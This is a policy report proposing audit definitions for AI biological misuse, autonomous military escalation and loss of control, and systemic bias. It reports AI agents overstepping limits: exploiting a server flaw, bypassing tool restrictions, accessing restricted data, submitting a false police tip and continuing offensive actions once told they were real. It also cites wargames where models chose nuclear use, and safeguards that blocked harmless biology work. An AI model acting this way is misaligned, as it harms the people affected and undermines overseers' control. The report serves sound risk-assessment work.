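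The Beam report draws too strong a conclusion. It states that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but it describes a comparison between two models. If both had helped equally, the difference would still have been close to zero. To rule out uplift, the developer would have needed a group without AI, and more participants. The report does acknowledge that its result is not statistically significant, includes a significant outlier and covers only one pathogen.

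Together, the trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped novices a lot with knowledge but only a little, if at all, with laboratory work. The trials are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

### How developers rate their newest models

Developers now usually add safeguards when they cannot rule out uplift. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when improved test results meant it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took similar precautions that year. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had.

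Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example of such a rating. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, where experts averaged 0.221. Biology experts who worked with it gave it a median uplift score of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be fully confident whether the model passed CB-1, but treated it as if it did. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 because its original ideas were weak, its judgment was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

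The CB-2 decision has become harder. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same decision for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

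Participants' opinions are weak evidence of uplift. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people with it became less convinced that it did. Exercises like these also take a lot of expert time, so an auditor in another country would find them hard to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence for Mythos 5.1, highlights this dependence on human-intensive tests.

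A shared record should have three results: uplift shown, uplift not ruled out, and uplift ruled out. If the only options were "yes" and "no", one auditor might record a precautionary rating as "yes" while another recorded the same evidence as "no". The record should also include the version of the threshold used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among the recent changes to its policy, so two CB-2 ratings may be based on different thresholds.

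### Biology alone or with other weapons

The crosswalk gave biological misuse its own category because assessing it requires different experts and tests from those used for other weapons. The Amazon trial adds evidence for keeping it separate. The share of AI-assisted plans rated expert-level was 69% for chemical, 19% for biological, 68% for radiological and 26% for nuclear weapons. The average, about 45%, is not close to any of these figures. A single finding for all CBRN weapons could have led the developer to add safeguards in the wrong field, since the only material uplift was radiological.

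There are still reasons to pool chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Laws and companies already do, and a small country may have only one team for all four. Anthropic combines chemical and biological risks. OpenAI keeps all four under one heading but prioritizes biology because it considers the potential harm greater. It also argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A private auditor could therefore give a pooled category a clean result without testing the nuclear part. Separate findings under a common CBRN heading would suit both sides, as long as auditors can mark a part as "not tested".

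### Separating research from misuse

Knowledge that could help an attacker is often knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty opened for signature in 1972, deals with this problem through its general purpose criterion. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine, but not in a quantity useful only for a weapon. Because the treaty does not rely on a list of forbidden agents, the ban also covers agents that did not exist when it was written.

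An auditor can apply this criterion to records of actual use by asking whether a peaceful purpose could justify the kind and extent of help the user sought. It is less useful before release, when there are no users whose purposes can be judged.

Judging a purpose is hard even with a real user. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) reported that the users included several scientists and state-backed research groups. A scientific post is therefore not proof of a peaceful purpose. Work that "could support" weapons development may still have a peaceful purpose,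 and the convention has no inspectors who could visit a laboratory and check. Relying on the model to judge purpose is also unsafe, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than another recent model, Claude Opus 5.

A definition that is too broad also treats harmless uses as dangerous. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes harmless requests that triggered these safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the tradeoff on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organizations can apply for a version of its newest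 models with looser safeguards. Samwald and colleagues encourage safeguards that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing useful medical abilities. A taxonomy that counted every correct answer about pathogens as a finding would classify a model that tutors medical students well as dangerous.

### Sharing a definition when the tests are secret

Auditors cannot publish their biological test questions, because some would show an attacker what to look for and public questions stop working as tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for one of the sets early. But if two countries keep their tests entirely secret from each other, they cannot know whether they mean the same thing by "substantial help".

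Much of the method can be made public without disclosing a workable plan. Anthropic published the scale its experts used to score uplift, and Gupta and colleagues published their rules for choosing participants and deciding whether uplift was material. Public rules do not guarantee good reporting, though. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met all the criteria of STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

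For the secret part, Samwald and colleagues let developers show that a test is reproducible by securely giving its data, code and methods to the EU's AI Office. An auditor in Japan or India would not have access to that material. Governments could instead let a few approved laboratories run each other's tests on the same models and publish only whether the results matched. If two laboratories agreed on nine models out of ten, readers could have some confidence in the definition, and the laboratories could examine the tenth in private.

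Harmless substitute tasks are another option. Anthropic asked teams to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, which requires some of the same planning skills as an attack. Countries could share such tasks freely, but they are only a rough guide, because a model that does well on the harmless version of a task may refuse or fail at the dangerous one.

### A model entry

The entry below is a constructed example. Its 10-point threshold follows Gupta and colleagues. The entry adds a relative threshold so that a rise from 1% to 3% among many novices would also count.

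| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | BIO-1, biological misuse |
| Definition | The model, with the tools its users can connect to it, substantially increases a person's chance of completing a critical stage of making, obtaining or using a biological agent or toxin to cause disease or death. |
| "Substantially" | The success rate rises by at least 10 percentage points or at least doubles. |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021. The auditor separately reports the difference from the best model already open to the public. |
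| Groups | A: people with basic training and known agents. B: experts and new agents. |
| Result | Uplift shown, not ruled out, or ruled out |
| Included | Advice, biological design tools, and AI agents that operate either; help to a user who hides the purpose or does not understand the danger; harm to people, animals or crops |
| Excluded | General teaching; help that adds nothing to the baseline; chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; in records of actual use, work that a peaceful purpose justifies in type and quantity |

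The word "critical" excludes ordinary laboratory skills. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of people with AI and 55.3% of people without it learned to grow cells, a routine skill in biology. The difference of 13.5 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance. Experts would have to agree on which stages are critical, and their list should stay with the approved laboratories. For the trial's core tasks taken together, the correct result would be "not ruled out", because the confidence interval includes a doubling.

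The first borderline case is a model that gives substantial help with a poison made by a plant. The poison is a chemical and cannot spread from person to person, but it comes from a living thing. The finding belongs under BIO-1 because the Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins, and Gupta and colleagues counted ricin, a toxin from castor beans, as biological. The auditor also records "toxin" in a separate field, so that a country that treats toxins as chemical weapons can reclassify the finding without retesting the model.

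In the other case, a government laboratory uses a model for vaccine research on a dangerous pathogen. The work is legitimate and falls under the exclusion. Later the staff ask for help producing far more of the pathogen than the vaccine project could use. Their stated purpose has not changed, but it no longer justifies the quantity, so the auditor records this use as a hazard under BIO-1. The auditor should not write that the laboratory is building a weapon, because someone who sees only the conversation with the model cannot rule out an innocent explanation.

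## Defining autonomous escalation

Autonomous escalation occurs when an AI system raises the stakes of a situation without a human deciding that it should. It differs from biological misuse, in which a person does the harm with a model's help. A defense official who hears "autonomous escalation" will probably think of AI pushing two states closer to war. A software engineer may think of an AI agent that does more than anyone authorized, like the one that changed the payroll record.

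### One code or two

Two yes-or-no questions separate the meanings. The cases in this table are constructed.

| | Raises the stakes between states | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays within its authority | A border defense system answers a false radar signal with a missile, as its operators configured it to | Ordinary operation, nothing to record |
| The system exceeds its authority | A model that staff asked only to draft a report puts forces on alert | The payroll fault |

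The main argument for separate codes is that the border system and the payroll agent need different remedies. The border system followed its operators' instructions, so they should slow it down or require a person to approve each launch. The payroll agent didn't follow instructions, so its developer has to retrain it or restrict its access. Testing them also takes different experts, which is enough to separate them under the Eticas rule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also separates them, placing autonomous weapons under misuse and agents that pursue the wrong goals under misalignment. But its misuse category requires somebody who intends harm. A government that buys a model for honest advice and gets advice tilted toward force isn't misusing anything, so adopting the paper's headings would leave that case uncategorized.

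One argument for a single code is that the two meanings may share a cause. An agent that works around a restriction instead of stopping resembles a model that never backs down in a wargame, and using one code for both would make such a pattern easier to see. A separate military code might also contain few cases, because governments keep most relevant ones secret. Some cases also fit both meanings, such as the model that puts forces on alert.

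Separate codes are still better, as long as a record can have two. If the system exceeded its authority, the main code is loss of control and the second code is military escalation. The same rule already applies to cyberattacks that a model carries out against its instructions.

### How AI could push a conflict upward

One mechanism is speed. Suppose two rival countries each have a system that answers any rise in the other's military readiness by going one step higher. If each response takes two minutes, both systems can follow their orders and still take the countries up ten steps in 20 minutes, perhaps before either leader has joined a call.

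Automation can also be attractive because it removes a human choice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have been more credible because people had less control over them. A government that wants an enemy to believe its threats therefore has a reason to give up control.

The remaining mechanism is advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) says that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers, even if people make the final choice. The short definition in the common core misses such cases because it covers only escalation "without a human decision". A general with three minutes to accept or reject a recommendation does make a decision, but can hardly check the advice. The full definition should therefore cover what a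 model recommends as well as what it does.

### What the wargames found

The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, had language models run invented nations. As Jensen and colleagues summarize it, most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

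Payne had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four thresholds.

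| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of a game against itself, so 14% means two cases out of 14 and 7% means one. In both of its cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step (a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to full war. Only Gemini chose full war deliberately. An auditor who recorded only outcomes would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

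No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, so an audit without deadlines would have found it fairly restrained. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 short scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, rather than running long games. They varied which country the model advised and how they described the danger. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of responses, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro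 had the highest rate of choosing nuclear use, at 1.9% of responses, but also the highest rate of choosing no escalation at all.

That 1.9% is not directly comparable with Payne's higher figures, because Payne counted games with many turns and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independent of the other turns, it would use them in about 26% of games of average length. This is still far below 64%, so the way of counting explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from differences in the models or scenarios, or from the pressure that builds up over a game.

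Smaller changes in a test can also change the results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent scripted the first nine rounds of a conflict, asked nine models to choose the tenth move, and varied only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, found that legal and moral framing strongly reduced escalation. Its "escalation rate" counts harsh rhetoric and economic pressure along with military posture, so it isn't comparable to a rate of nuclear threats.

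### Whether simulations predict real use

There are good reasons to doubt that a model would behave in a real crisis as it does in a game. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because all nine models would then engage with it. Payne's games always produced a winner, which real nuclear wars might not. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that a model's answers in a test may not match its answers elsewhere. Military versions of models may also differ from public ones. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of military decision-making, acknowledges that its laptop setup cannot perfectly mirror classified equipment and that its results are a snapshot of early 2026.

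Jensen and colleagues had military officers review some of their scenarios, and the officers judged all of those valid. This makes the questions plausible, but it doesn't show that the answers predict anything. The researchers write that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so an official who asked the same question twice could easily get different advice. That inconsistency is a fault in an adviser whether or not the game resembles a war. The claim that models are too aggressive is harder to support. Threatening force is sometimes the right policy, so the claim needs a human comparison, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people make the same choices. A shared test should give the same scenarios to trained people and report the difference, much as an uplift trial compares people with and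 without a model.

### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first such joint statement, but it included no means of verification and did not cover AI that detects an attack or drafts the options. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some form of this promise, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In the benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea.

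Governments have agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons but not on whether the rules will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and a mandate to negotiate a treaty failed because the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law is enough. A campaign group counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

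The UN talks on autonomous weapons will probably produce definitions that a taxonomy could borrow for only part of this category. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That description excludes a model that recommends that a president strike, but it may include a ship's defense system that shoots down an incoming missile without escalating the conflict. Even if the taxonomy's designers waited for the UN text, they would still have to define escalation.

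### What military exclusions mean for audits

Laws on AI mostly leave out military use. The EU and South Korea exempt purely military systems. California excludes lawful federal activity, so a lawful use of a model by the US military would not count as a catastrophic risk, no matter how many people it killed.

A taxonomy could follow these laws and drop the category, which would make it easier for governments to sign, but readers of the statistics might then assume the risk doesn't exist. At the other extreme, the taxonomy could cover weapons and command systems in service. Auditors would rarely get access to them, and the few governments that allowed access would look worse than those that refused.

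The practical middle course is to classify tendencies of general-purpose models before release and leave deployed military systems to voluntary annexes. The exclusions depend on how people use a system, and a model sold to both banks and armies also has civilian uses. Auditors also don't need secret access to test it, since Jensen and colleagues reached all eight of their models through the companies' own interfaces or ordinary commercial services. If a country's auditors may not examine military use, the record should read "not examined" rather than "no finding".

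### What counts as loss of control

When escalation refers to an AI agent, it means loss of control, which several texts define differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models, compares several of these definitions. The EU Code refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition classes loss of control as a malfunction, so a record that cites the report should name the edition. SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it.

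A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has the broadest definition. It includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, which, read literally, covers most software bugs.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a definition that an auditor can check against computer records. Let sₜ be the state of the environment at time t, aₜ the agent's action, A(sₜ) the set of actions the operator has authorized, and Δ(sₜ, aₜ) the change the action makes outside the agent. Control is lost if, at some time t,

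aₜ ∉ A(sₜ) and Δ(sₜ, aₜ) ≠ ∅,

and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that only considers a forbidden action, or tries one that the system blocks, has not escaped control.

The table applies the definitions to three cases. The deleted database case is based on a real event that Stix and colleagues mention, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Does it count as loss of control? | An agent deletes a company's database although its instructions forbid any change | An agent tries to do so, but a safeguard blocks it | An agent copies itself to servers nobody can reach, and harms no one |
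|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | No, people regained control easily | No | Yes |
| SB 53, as a reportable incident | No, unless someone dies or is injured | No | No, unless someone dies or is injured |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Missing Boundary* | Yes | No | Yes, if nobody authorized the copying |

The last definition is the easiest to apply, but it has two weaknesses. An agent that reads confidential files may change nothing except a line in a log, and it isn't obvious whether that should count as a change. The definition also assumes that the operator has specified what is authorized. Instructions such as "tidy up the project folder" don't specify this fully, and two auditors could interpret them differently.

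### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues try to settle the disagreement by grading loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 relevant scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop, which includes both preventing further unintended actions by the AI system and interrupting the harm it has already set in motion. Persistence does not cover how hard it is to undo harm that has already occurred, so it differs from irreversibility, which the severity scale proposed earlier leaves to a separate field.

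| Degree | Meaning | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps costly to contain, but possible | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

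The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They do not regard any of the boundaries as exact.

The scheme gives officials terms to distinguish a deleted database from human extinction, but it is less developed as a measuring tool. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both axes, so every scenario has equal severity and persistence, and the graph effectively has one dimension. It cannot show an agent that copies itself widely but does no harm (persistent but not severe), or one that wipes a hospital's records in a second and then stops (severe but not persistent). Money is also an awkward measure of deaths. The hypothetical water plant accident, with 95 people dead or seriously ill, would be bounded loss of control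 at California's implied $20 million per casualty ($1.9 billion in total), but possibly just a deviation if the auditor counted only damage to the plant.

The damage in the 12 scenarios ranges from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none of them is a deviation, which is the degree that real events fall into.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such events. During tests and internal work, Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data behind a restriction, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic notified the federal, state and local US government agencies that ran some of the websites, and briefed the White House. It described the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior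 as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip was marked as spam. Police objected that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

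If Anthropic's account is right, everything in the October report is a deviation. The more serious incidents of July and September most likely are too, since no one has estimated their cost at anywhere near $1.4 billion. A degree that includes both a junk form and a break-in is too broad for an auditor. The five-level severity scale separates cases within it somewhat better, although the October cases would all be at level 1. An outside auditor would also want to check Anthropic's word "minimal". Readers cannot check it, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details to protect their systems.

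The false tip also shows why an operator's definition of authority matters. The model's task was to act on webpages, which can include filling in forms. Anthropic thinks Claude should not have submitted the tip, and few people would disagree. But an auditor who looked only for a broken written instruction might not have found one.

### Precursor or ordinary malfunction

People disagree about whether such events are early signs of a catastrophe or the kind of fault that any new technology has. Anthropic's September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents contains evidence for both views. Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models acted only to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and did not coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to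 carry out a cyberattack. These findings are consistent with an ordinary malfunction in an unusual setting.

If a model malfunctions only because it mistakes reality for a simulation, the malfunction should stop once the model learns the situation is real. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This is the strongest evidence that the mistake was not the only cause, though it comes from a single edited transcript.

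Stix and colleagues argue that once AI systems have enough access to critical infrastructure, a malfunction could cause loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment. They therefore reject the assumption, on which the dispute partly rests, that only misalignment could lead to disaster. On their view, the danger of the next event depends more on what the system can reach than on whether this one was a malfunction. They argue from theory and give no probabilities, but their argument fits the payroll agent, whose fault would be much worse at a power company.

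Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage false alarms, which make officials skeptical, and also make real warning signs harder to spot. In a post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic treats small failures as "concrete anchor points" for threats that are otherwise abstract. If an agent has altered records or hidden a code change, researchers can measure how often similar behavior occurs and build safeguards against it. An audit record can serve this purpose without the word "precursor". It needs to present facts that both camps would accept, such as whether the agent hid what it did, in the same form every time, so that people can see whether such behavior is becoming more frequent.

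### Two model entries

Both entries are constructed examples. The first replaces the short definition of military escalation in the common core.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | ESC-1, military escalation |
| Definition | In a crisis or conflict between states, the model tends to take or recommend steps that raise the level of threat or force, although nobody instructed it to, and does so more readily than trained people who have the same facts. |
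| Steps | No escalation, conventional threat, conventional force, nuclear threat, nuclear force |
| Test conditions | Repeated runs; options in random order; several countries and languages; with and without a deadline; options to concede or to decline |
| "More readily" | The share of answers at or above a step is at least 10 percentage points higher than among the trained people. |
| Result | Escalation shown, not ruled out, or ruled out |
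| Recorded separately | What the model chose and what then happened; how often repeated runs agree |
| Included | General-purpose models, including those that only advise |
| Excluded | Systems built only for military use, which countries may report in an annex; analysis that recommends nothing; actions against instructions, which go under LOC-1 with ESC-1 as the second code |

GLM-4.7, which chose nuclear options in 23% of responses, would be rated "not ruled out" because no trained people answered the same prompts. If trained people had answered them and chosen nuclear options 10% of the time, the 13-point difference would pass the threshold, but if they had chosen them 15% of the time, the 8-point difference would not.

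| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | LOC-1, loss of control |
| Definition | The model takes, or tends to take, actions that its operator did not authorize, or acts in ways that stop people from reliably directing, correcting or shutting it down. |
| Authority | Written instructions and permissions. Where these are silent, the auditor states what the operator would have refused and why. |
| Severity | Levels 1 to 5 on the common scale. Only levels 4 and 5 count in statistics on catastrophic risk. |
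| Persistence | 1: stops by itself or by ordinary means within an hour. 2: takes days or outside help. 3: takes weeks or longer. 4: nobody knows how to stop it. |
| Time to detection | From the first unauthorized action until a person notices |
| Pattern (yes, no or unknown) | Did the agent pursue anything beyond its task? Did it hide its actions? Did it continue after learning that the effects were real? Did it work with other agents? |
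| Included | Reading data without permission, even if nothing changes; blocked attempts, as hazards or near misses |
| Excluded | Wrong answers; harmful actions that an authorized user directs; autonomy that the operator knowingly granted |

For the false tip in Philadelphia, the auditor would write that the instructions did not mention police forms, but that no operator would have approved a false report about a killing. The case is a near miss because detectives could have wasted time on it. It has severity 1 and persistence 1, because the agent sent one form and there was nothing left to stop. Time to detection would be up to two months, during which an agent with wider access could do a great deal.

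## Defining systemic bias and deciding whether it belongs

Systemic bias, or recurring unequal treatment of groups, mostly causes harm through individually small events, such as a refused loan, whereas biological misuse or autonomous escalation could cause a disaster in a single event. Designers have to define bias and decide how to measure it before they can decide whether it belongs in a taxonomy of catastrophic risk.

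### Bias in an answer, a system and a society

An auditor can sometimes see bias in a single output, for example when a chatbot insults an ethnic group. Bias is harder to detect when a model advises a bank to turn down an applicant from a minority, because nobody can tell from that answer alone whether the applicant's background mattered. The auditor can submit the application again with only the name changed and compare the answers. Because a model's answers vary between identical runs, the auditor has to repeat each pair many times.

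Bias in a system's decisions is a difference in rates between groups. MIT distinguishes two forms. Unfair discrimination is unequal treatment, often based on race, gender or another sensitive characteristic, as when a hiring tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Unequal performance means that a system is less accurate or effective for some groups, as when a speech recognition system misunderstands a regional accent.

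Facebook's delivery of job advertisements is a real case of the first form. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the way Facebook's algorithm delivers these advertisements was discriminatory. France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who saw the advertisements, a gap that women who weren't shown them had no way of detecting.

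Bias across a society builds up when many biased decisions reinforce each other. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. If past policing was biased against some districts, the software sends more patrols there. Those patrols record more offences, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. An audit of one model cannot measure this bias, because it depends on who uses the model and what they do with the results. The auditor can only measure bias in the model's own decisions and record how widely the developer expects people to use it.

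### A two-point gap over 50 million decisions

In a constructed example, a model wrongly refuses 5% of qualified applicants from the majority and 7% of those from a disadvantaged group. If institutions use it for 50 million decisions a year about qualified people from the disadvantaged group, it makes 3.5 million wrongful refusals. At the majority's rate it would make 2.5 million, so the two-point gap causes a million extra wrongful refusals a year.

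A small audit would probably miss the gap. With 100 test cases per group, the auditor would expect five wrongful refusals in one group and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 2,200 qualified test cases from each group.

The severity of a million refusals depends on what people were refused. On the five-level scale proposed earlier, an average loss of $500 per refusal would total $500 million, which is level 3. An average loss of $5,000 would be level 4. Financial losses alone would reach level 5 only if they averaged more than $100,000 per refusal. But if the model decided who received medical treatment, more than one death per 200 extra refusals would reach level 5.

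The harm from a biased tool also depends on what it is compared with. An expert in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues discussed a formula that estimates how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members are then less likely to receive a transplant. The expert supposed that this caused dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, and asked what to compare those deaths with. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance does not cover, they might be no better off without the formula.

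As with uplift, an auditor should therefore report two comparisons, one between groups and one with whatever the model replaces. If a model with a two-point gap replaced loan officers whose gap was six points, it would still be biased, but it would reduce discrimination.

### Three fairness measures that conflict

The two-point gap is a gap in wrongful refusals, which is only one way to measure fairness. Let D = 1 mean that a lender approves an application, Y = 1 that the applicant would repay the loan, and A and B be two groups. Three common measures are:

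| Measure | Formula | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 \| A) = P(D = 1 \| B) | The share of all applicants who get a loan |
| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 \| Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 \| Y = 1, B) | The share of those able to repay who get a loan |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 \| D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 \| D = 1, B) | The share of approved borrowers who repay |

In another constructed example, 1,000 people from each group apply. In group A, 600 would repay, but in group B, which is poorer, only 300 would. The model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

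| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 540 | 270 |
| Would repay, refused | 60 | 30 |
| Would not repay, approved | 40 | 70 |
| Would not repay, refused | 360 | 630 |
| Share of applicants approved | 58% | 34% |
| Share of those able to repay who are approved | 90% | 90% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 93% | 79% |

The model passes the test of equal opportunity and fails the other two. To achieve demographic parity by raising group B's approvals to 58%, the lender would have to approve 240 more people from that group. Only 30 of those it refused would repay, so at least 210 of the new loans would fail, and those borrowers could end up in debt they cannot pay.

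Predictive parity conflicts with equal opportunity for a mathematical reason, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out in 2017. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, v the share of approved borrowers who repay, m the share of good applicants whom the model refuses, and f the share of bad applicants whom it approves. Then

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If p differs between two groups but v and m are the same, f has to differ, unless the model makes no wrong approvals. For group B to have the same v and m as group A, the model could approve only 20 of group B's 700 bad applicants, or about 3%, while it approves 10% of those in group A. It would have to be much better at spotting bad risks in group B than in group A.

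Two honest auditors could therefore test this lender and disagree, one finding bias because approval rates differ between groups and the other finding none because rates of wrongful refusal do not. Governments have to agree on a main measure for a shared category. The share of qualified people refused is probably the best choice, since it counts people who are denied something they should have had. It is hard to measure for a real lender, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Before a system is released, auditors can avoid this problem by testing it on invented applicants and deciding in advance which are qualified, although they may not resemble real applicants.

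Auditors should also report the four counts for each group, as in the first four rows of the table. A country whose law uses a different measure could then calculate it without repeating the test.

In the EU, the draft standard prEN 18283 will help determine how to test AI systems for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10 of the AI Act, according to Napolitano. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano argues that limited transparency and oversight still leave companies with considerable power to define fairness. A taxonomy that only required companies to "meet a recognized fairness measure" would have the same weakness, because the lender in the example could pick the one measure it passes.

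### The case for including bias

Hacker and colleagues make the most developed argument for treating large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. They judge systemic risk by four criteria: the scale and scope of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex connections that let failures spread. Bias can meet all four. For example, if members of a group learn that banks and employers keep turning them down, qualified members may stop applying, and no count of refusals would include that loss.

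The strongest argument for including systemic bias is that its errors can be correlated. If hundreds of services use the same biased model, the bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Separate models can also make the same errors when developers train them on similar data.

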